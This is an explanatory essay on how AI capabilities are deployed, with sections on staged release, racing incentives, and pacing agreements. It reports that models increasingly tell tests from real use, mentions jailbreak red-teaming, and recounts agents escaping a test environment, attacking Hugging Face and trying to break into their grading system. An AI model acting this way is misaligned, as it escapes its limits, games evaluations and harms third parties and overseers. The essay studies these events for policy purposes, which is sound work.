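# Legitimate criteria for deciding which AI capabilities may be deployed

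## What a decision to deploy an AI capability is

Deploying an AI capability means letting people use something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. The users may be the developer's own staff, a few chosen customers or the whole public. In the United States, the companies that build the models have mostly made this decision themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with each major model, that the same skill could speed up attackers if everyone had it. The company gave the model only to a small group of partners for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. Within weeks, the government became involved in deciding who could use the model when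 the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

### Capability, model and product

A general-purpose AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called its "weight", and training adjusts these weights until the network does well on a very large body of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives a fuller account. The finished model is a huge file of weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it.

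A capability is harder to define, because developers do not install it as a separate part. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos is good at security work because it is good at code in general, and a model that understands a complex program well enough to change it can also find its security flaws. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the capabilities of frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) also depend on context, the wording of the request, and the tools and other software connected to them. A model that fails at a task in a chat window may succeed when given a code editor and a few hours.

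The product a customer gets is the model plus an interface, a price, terms of use, and safeguards such as filters and monitoring. One model can support several products. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to everyone and offered Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners, and Anthropic states that the two are the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5, so only a vetted defender who asks for an exploitable flaw in a piece of server software gets the stronger model's help. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry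 filters off and the cyber filters still on.

The reason to sort people rather than requests is that harmless and dangerous requests often look the same. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The models did well, and the company noted that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. It therefore made Fable's filters broad enough to divert most questions about biology and chemistry, and accepted that they would catch harmless ones. The filters as a whole trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they may affect most of a biologist's work.

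Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from holding that no existing safeguards were sufficient to a public release in under three months. The capability had not decreased in that time, but the safeguards had improved, according to Anthropic.

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, define an "access style" as a way of using some part of a model, such as chatting with it, training it further or inspecting its weights. An "access regime" is the full set of styles that a developer grants to different groups. For example, a developer might give the weights to a government safety institute, let trusted researchers retrain the model through a controlled service, and give the public a chat window. They claim that risk depends on the regime as well as on the model, which means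 that no one can judge whether a model is safe to release without knowing who will get access and in what form.

### The stages, and which of them a developer can undo

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing a model on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The scale starts once there is a model to release, and two decisions come before that point.

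One decision is whether to train the model at all, and how far. Stopping at this stage prevents all later harms and benefits, but it is also when the developer has the least information. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explain that developers train models on a simple objective, usually predicting the next fragment of text, and that nobody can reliably forecast the broad abilities that result. They suggested assessing risk before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations. The developer can also test "snapshots" of the model during training, and early signs of this kind alerted Anthropic to Mythos. At that point, the developer can still halt the run or delete the model.

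The other decision is whether to let the company's own staff use the model. This is already deployment, because the model writes code, runs commands and acts on real systems. Before giving staff wide access to Mythos, Anthropic held a 24-hour review for the first time, to check that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Wide internal use began on 24 February, more than a month before the system card was published. Anthropic could have withdrawn access at any time, but that would not have undone what the model had already done. The card describes a few troubling actions by early internal versions, as well as problems in the company's safety processes that were discovered only after staff had begun using the model.

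Giving only selected users access lets defenders repair software before attackers have a comparable tool, and lets the developer see how the model behaves in real work. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can revoke access, though Solaiman notes that users can still share a password or a screen. If the selected users receive the weights, the developer must rely on those users not to pass them on. In 2022, Stability AI staged the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by first offering it as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

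Public access through a service lets anyone with an account use the capability without the developer releasing the weights. The developer can log activity, limit the rate of use, tighten a filter, block an account or switch the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted Camille Stewart Gloster, who runs a security advisory firm, on companies that had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences until the halt cut their trial period short. Switching a model off does not take a working exploit away from an attacker who already has one, or stop a rival that has collected enough of the model's answers from training another model on them. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts at this second practice, called distillation.

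Publishing a model's weights is a different kind of decision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, which gives this account some credibility. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer see who uses them or trace abuse to its source. Users can remove the safeguards by further training, and sometimes do so by accident, since even harmless training data can weaken them. If the developer fixes a flaw, users don't have to install the new version.

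The same authors list the benefits of releasing model weights openly. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and researchers can study the model's internals in ways that a hosted service does not allow. Hospitals and others with sensitive data can run the model on their own premises, speakers of neglected languages can adapt it, and fewer people depend on a handful of firms. They add that fewer people can misuse frontier models than it might seem, because running and retraining the largest ones takes money and expertise, so the main worry is well-resourced attackers. They conclude that weight release should remain possible, but that the warning levels before release should be set more conservatively than for a hosted model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar position, proposing tiers of release and open weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively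 mitigated.

It seems right that an irreversible step should need better evidence than a reversible one, but waiting preserves the choice only until someone else publishes something comparable.

### Who takes part and what they know

The developer knows more about the model than anyone else does. But it knows less about what society will do with the model than about the model itself, and Solaiman observes that a single organisation rarely has the range of expertise to judge that. During training and internal use, outsiders know little beyond what the company chooses or is obliged to tell them.

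Outside evaluators usually start shortly before release, with whatever access and time they are given. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had only a brief initial period with Fable 5. Regulators see what developers report, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted reporting requirements. Governments do know some things that developers don't, above all about hostile states and organised criminals. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which said that governments and specialised firms were better placed to track the most skilled attackers.

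Customers know their own work, so they can see where a product fails at it, but not how the developer weighed the risks of serving them. Most of the public has the developer's system card and press reports to go on. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with the skill and hardware can examine the model, but the developer can no longer see how people use it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, praised Anthropic's restraint over Mythos but argued that such a decision should not rest on one developer's judgement, since little would compel the next developer to show similar restraint. Knowing the most about a model does not by itself make it legitimate for a company to decide for everyone else.

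### How testers look for a dangerous capability

Testers start from a specific harm. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with potentially catastrophic effect. Nobody can test this by having people make and use such a weapon, so testers break the task into parts they can measure safely.

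Some parts of a capability suit automated tests, in which the model attempts many tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a planted flaw in a program. In an uplift trial, one group of people works on a task with the model's help and another works without it, and the difference between their results estimates how much the model adds. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous assistance from the model. Outside bodies, including governments, then run their own tests.

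When a model refuses to discuss pathogens, testers learn about its safeguards but not how much it knows. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful only" version without safeguards, to learn what the model can do, and tests the safeguards separately. For Fable 5, the company paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past all the safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in the short time it had.

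These methods can prove that a model has a capability, but they are much worse at proving that it lacks one, because a better prompt or tool might have drawn it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed. Strong models can also reach the ceiling of a test. Mythos did so on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied on trends across models and on the impressions of its own staff, which it calls inherently subjective. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos had crossed the weapons threshold, and applied the safeguards regardless. Someone still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, because test results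 cannot determine that.

### GPT-2, 2019

Staged release predates Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full version because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company first released a much smaller version, then released larger ones over nine months.

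| Release in 2019 | Size of the published model |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Each step published a model's weights, so OpenAI could not undo it and could only decline to take the next one. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the models, including the larger ones not yet public. A team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10: the 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company judged too low to rely on alone.

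Other groups reproduced GPT-2 during the delay, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. A student in Munich built a copy and decided not to publish it, but students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it was feasible. The delay gained some months, roughly what OpenAI had claimed at the start. Critics doubted from the beginning that it was worthwhile. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for immediate release without claiming to know the right answer.

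The outcome did not settle the argument. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but it had been watching public forums, where states and serious criminals do not discuss their plans. Nine months of monitoring by one company cannot show whether the model was harmless all along or the delay helped.

Solaiman's survey lists DeepMind's Gopher and Google's Imagen as fully closed, so the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz overstates when he calls Mythos, in *Claude Mythos*, the first model since GPT-2 to be withheld entirely from the public at first. He is more convincing about the reasons. OpenAI acted in 2019 on a general worry about what easily generated text might do, whereas Anthropic had seen working exploits. Both companies chose the partners and judged the evidence themselves, although OpenAI did ask governments to consider tracking the progress of such systems to better inform later decisions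 about publication.

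## Why AI developers race and when they would stop

Racing means developing or releasing AI faster than one would choose if rivals had to keep the same pace. A company that expects others to catch up within months, as they did with GPT-2, has less reason to wait, and may hurry even when it believes that hurrying is dangerous. Ordinary competition also makes companies fast, but a company that is merely competing would keep its pace even if rivals had to match it. A company that releases a coding model in March is racing if it would have chosen June, to test for longer, had its choice also set the date for every rival. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is racing or merely competing, since any company can claim that it would slow down if the others did.

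### Two companies with a choice

Suppose two companies can each race or slow down, with invented payoffs in billions of dollars. If both slow down, each earns 60. If only one races, it wins most of the market and earns 100, while the other earns 20. If both race, they spend more and split the market, so each earns 50. But if one or both race, a disaster may leave both with nothing. The table shows their average earnings at two probabilities of disaster.

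| | 10% chance of disaster | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races, one slows down | 90 for the racer, 18 for the other | 50 for the racer, 10 for the other |
| Both race | 45 each | 25 each |

At a 10% chance of disaster, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. It earns 90 instead of 60 if the other slows down, and 45 instead of 18 if the other races. Both therefore race and earn 45, although both would earn 60 if they both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At a 50% chance, a company that races against a slow rival earns 50 instead of 60, so each prefers to slow down if the other does. Each still prefers to race if the other races, because it earns 25 instead of 10. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. With these payoffs,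 the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 40%.

An agreement to slow down needs a penalty in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company gains 30 by breaking its promise, so the penalty must be above 30, or above 60 if inspectors catch only half of all violations. In the stag hunt, neither company gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, but each must be more than 60% confident that the other will slow down for slowing down to be the better choice. Inspections can provide that confidence.

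*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the contest to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is probably a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the other does. Here, cooperating means pausing. If one developer has paused, the other does better to pause too when the chance that racing ends in disaster is high enough. The post treats disaster as much worse than earning nothing, which lowers this threshold. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because a developer racing against a paused rival is in no danger of losing.

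When the danger is small, both sides may prefer that both go fast, which is ordinary competition. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts this way. Each player earns 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Mutual safety becomes better for both only when the risk that players can build up over the rounds exceeds about 13%.

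Even great danger may not stop a race. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a disaster shared by everyone does not deter developers once a race is under way. The two-company example shows this in a simple form. If its rival is certain to race, a company compares 50 for racing with 20 for holding back. The chance of survival multiplies both numbers equally, so racing is the better choice unless ruin is certain. Tan proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the winner's prize, so that being first matters less.

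Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more hopeful in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model two countries deciding whether to hurry towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most tasks. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, though the countries may still race. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the countries in this model have yet to choose, whereas in Tan's model the rival accelerates by default. The risks therefore seem to restrain two developers only while each still believes that the other might stop.

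### More rivals and more information

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

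A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team slightly reduces its safety level s, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The reduction also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which has a probability of 1/n with n equal teams. The gain equals the expected loss when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

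With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about its own carelessness. Lower enmity makes teams more careful, and two teams with an enmity of 0.5 take full precautions.

In this model, information increases the danger. When all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leading team takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, and almost none when the runner-up is close. For two teams with the same values of μ and e, this information raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

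Both effects have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the outcome safer, because only weak teams take risks and they seldom beat many competitors. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own.

### When two companies would pause

The teams in that model choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which could be research on controlling AI or the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

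There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company stays at or below this safety line. Once it goes above the line, both companies face a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The rate can rise as the leader moves further above the line. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

Before any disaster, a company's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed. A racing company moves faster than the safety line by 1 − g. If both race, each gains extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If one keeps to the line while the other races, the slower one forgoes (1 − g)α of growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two amounts are the boundaries between racing and restraint when compared with the "effective hazard", a single number for the danger that companies would face by racing from the safety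 line.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and pacing cannot last. Above 1, the danger is so great that a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows down, so permanent racing cannot last either.

Between the boundaries, both outcomes are possible, as in the stag hunt. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a company slightly ahead of its rival can keep to the safety line until the rival catches up, and both stay safe if the rival then slows down too. If the rival races regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down first and 0.3448 by racing at once, a small difference but enough to rule out slowing down.

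A pause can also come too late, because models already above the safety line remain dangerous while the companies wait. Waiting also slows growth. If safety is far enough behind, the companies keep racing. They can sustain restraint more easily when safety research is faster, when the hazard is higher and when they care more about distant profits.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its progress for a time L can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing therefore holds only if this delay is short enough, but above the upper boundary it holds at any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

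This reverses Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. In their model, teams can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up. In the newer model, companies can respond when a rival speeds up by speeding up too, so neither gains much from a move the other will soon notice. The newer model seems closer to the situation of frontier companies, which release AI models repeatedly and watch each other's releases.

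Two profit-seeking companies can therefore pause without a government, but only if the hazard threatens their own profits enough and safety is not too far behind. In intermediate cases, they must also see each other's progress quickly and expect each other to slow down.

### Racing compared with a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large the gap between racing and restraint could be. In its model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. When they race, they put 50% into capability research and 5% into safety, and the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common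 rule instead sets the same capability research share for all three, at the level that maximises their joint returns, that share falls to 0.06%, the period lengthens to 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe drops to about 6%.

A single company would need a larger cut in risk than the industry as a whole to accept a month's delay. Gan measures this as a cut in accumulated hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The industry would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25%, which covers the cost of waiting for its returns. A single company would need 0.75%, because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. It would also lose ground in the race for market leadership, which raises the figure to 8.3%.

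Neither cause produces the full race alone. Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%. If the contest remains but each company takes into account all the hazard it creates, the chance is 33%. The chance also depends on the number of rivals, and is 53% with two racing companies and 81% with four. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the number of rivals matters.

If only one company adopts the 0.06% share, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Forcing every company to put more computing power into safety also works poorly, because the companies race harder in response. When 25% is reserved for safety, they put all the rest into capability research.

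| What the three companies do | Share spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 5% | 75.0% |
| All race | 25% | 53.6% |
| One slows down, two race | 5% | 57% |
| All follow the common rule | 5% | 5.8% |
| All follow the common rule | 25% | 4.1% |
| All follow a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 5% | 47% |

These figures are outputs of a model, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until companies would choose to spend 50% on research. Because Gan set the competition to fit an assumed speed, the model cannot show that competition makes companies go this fast.

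Gan also assumes that companies keep the same research share throughout, that income from customers does not affect their choice, that computing power doubles every six months however slowly the companies go, and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. To reach the lowest figures, companies must almost stop capability research for nearly six years. If they delay by only a year, most of the benefit disappears.

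The gain also depends on how dangerous racing is to begin with. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest fits the assumed 50% share, because companies would go faster than that even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, but argues that the chance should be higher in a full-speed takeoff than in general. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. In the two-company example, too, a company that slows down alone does not change the danger.

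### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to the United States and China. But states have more at stake than profits, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes dangers that models of competing companies leave out. AI strength is harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so two governments may judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win a war. Fear of being overtaken could also make them quick to strike in a crisis.

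RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a one-off game in which two states sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first make matters worse, while a growing risk to everyone's survival could make cooperation possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) calculates how high the costs must be before a moratorium serves each state's own interest. Seeing a rival's progress matters for states as it does for companies, but it is harder because a rival state can refuse to let evaluators in.

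Some researchers deny that racing serves a state's interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, an effect that is missing from a table of fixed payoffs. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American attempt to get there first could prompt China to start racing.

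These models of the race apply poorly to open-weight AI. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company publishes every capability finding as soon as it is made. Nobody can then get ahead, and each company bears the full hazard of its own research, so all of them slow to the common pace. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes late and leaves some research private. It also helps foreign rivals. The hazard in Gan's model is loss of control over AI, and in Fudenberg and Koh's it depends only on the most advanced company. Neither model includes an attacker who downloads an older AI model and removes its safeguards, a danger that remains even if every leading company pauses.

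The models also assume that everyone agrees about the hazard, as Abraham and colleagues state for their two countries. Suppose one company in the worked example believes the chance of disaster is 10% and the other believes it is 50%. The optimist races whatever the other does. The pessimist knows this and races too, because racing gives it 25 and holding back gives it 10. An agreement therefore needs a penalty big enough to restrain the least worried company. Such disagreements could last a long time, because it is hard to prove through testing that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

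Even companies that agreed on everything would slow down only as far as it served their own interests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs the companies only their future profits. Below the lower boundary, both companies prefer to race, however much other people stand to lose, so an agreement between them would not stop the race. Gan's common rule also maximises the companies' own returns and leaves out consumers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

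## Attempts by companies and states to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Automated AI development means using AI to build better AI. The request was modest, since building these tools would not by itself slow development.

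In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he did not think the call was genuine. The statement does not require Anthropic to do anything until rivals meet the condition, so it is weak evidence of the company's intentions either way.

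### Amodei's two proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was an accident at OpenAI in July. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that about 1,200 AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped from a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company unconnected with the test, and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

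In his view a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and he thought that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that others can verify what it promises.
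2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, which does not slow anything by itself.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a US law with five principles. Three concern risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and the other two concern speed. The pacing principle would bar companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a model more advanced than any before it would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, and a qualified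 agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work.

Suppose each new model takes 180 days of research at today's speed, and doubles the speed of research once the company starts using it. If the company uses each model immediately, the second model arrives 90 days after the first, and the third 45 days after the second. If the company waits 60 days before using each model, it completes a third of the work on the second model at the old speed during the wait. The rest takes another 60 days at double speed, so the second model arrives 120 days after the first.

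| Waiting period | From first model to second | From second model to third |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 45 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 52 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 75 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 90 days |

The 60-day wait adds 30 days each time, which lengthens the first gap by a third and the second by two-thirds. So the rule has more effect as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei wants it to matter. Anthropic's 14-day wait would change little at these speeds. Neither version limits what researchers do with older models in the meantime.

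### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them. A pact between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as such a pact, because rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

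The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead examines, testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are told and pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is then no agreement to prosecute. It is high if the companies sign a contract with each other. If each signs separately with the same auditor, the risk lies in between, because one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A prosecutor would use the commitments, notices and penalties that keep companies to a pause as evidence of an agreement.

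Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and held that the Sherman Act does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. Felstead accepts that a court might treat AI more leniently, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

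Amodei proposed a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce competition law, replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allowed cooperation on safety and offered to meet with any company that had a concern. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, also saw no need for a waiver in his company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But those talks appeared to be about safety in general rather than slowing down, according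 to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Companies can probably share warnings about attacks and dangerous model behaviour under existing law, and a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity supports this. As Mondaq points out, that statement does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, but it would not clearly protect an agreement to train models more slowly. In September it was reportedly part of the annual defence bill. By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*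 (Koenig, 2026).

Felstead thinks a law would be the cleanest solution. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June he also thought this was the least likely solution in the near term. In his second essay, Amodei asks for something close to such a law.

### Checking compliance

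An agreement to slow down needs a limit on something inspectors can measure. The usual candidate is the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. To estimate it, an inspector multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the fraction of that speed actually achieved, and the training time. A data centre with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of that speed, performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would pass a limit of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

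The inspector therefore has to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are used for. Sales records can show how many chips a company has bought, and visits to data centres can show whether they are all there. Their use is harder to establish, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a model the next. A company could also split one training run between several sites, or find a method that gets the same capability from less computing. As such methods are found, a limit on computing becomes looser unless someone lowers it or restricts research as well.

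A company violates Amodei's waiting period when its staff use a model for a kind of work the rule forbids. Only someone inside the company could see this, so counting chips would not reveal a breach. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, adds that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and therefore what its 14-day rule covers.

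OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a public measure of progress, and said on 30 November that it would publish its own progress on it, even though the information is commercially sensitive. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Published scores would help rivals see how fast OpenAI is moving, but rivals would have to trust the company's own figures and would learn nothing about any model it did not disclose.

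Even with perfect measurements, some decisions would remain. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

### Companies that do not join

If one company slows down alone, the main effect may be that another company takes the lead. Anthropic has said this about itself, and in Gan's model one company's restraint removed little of the danger.

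*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of Amodei's proposal within hours. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. According to *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026), Musk wrote that Amodei was right but gave no details. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

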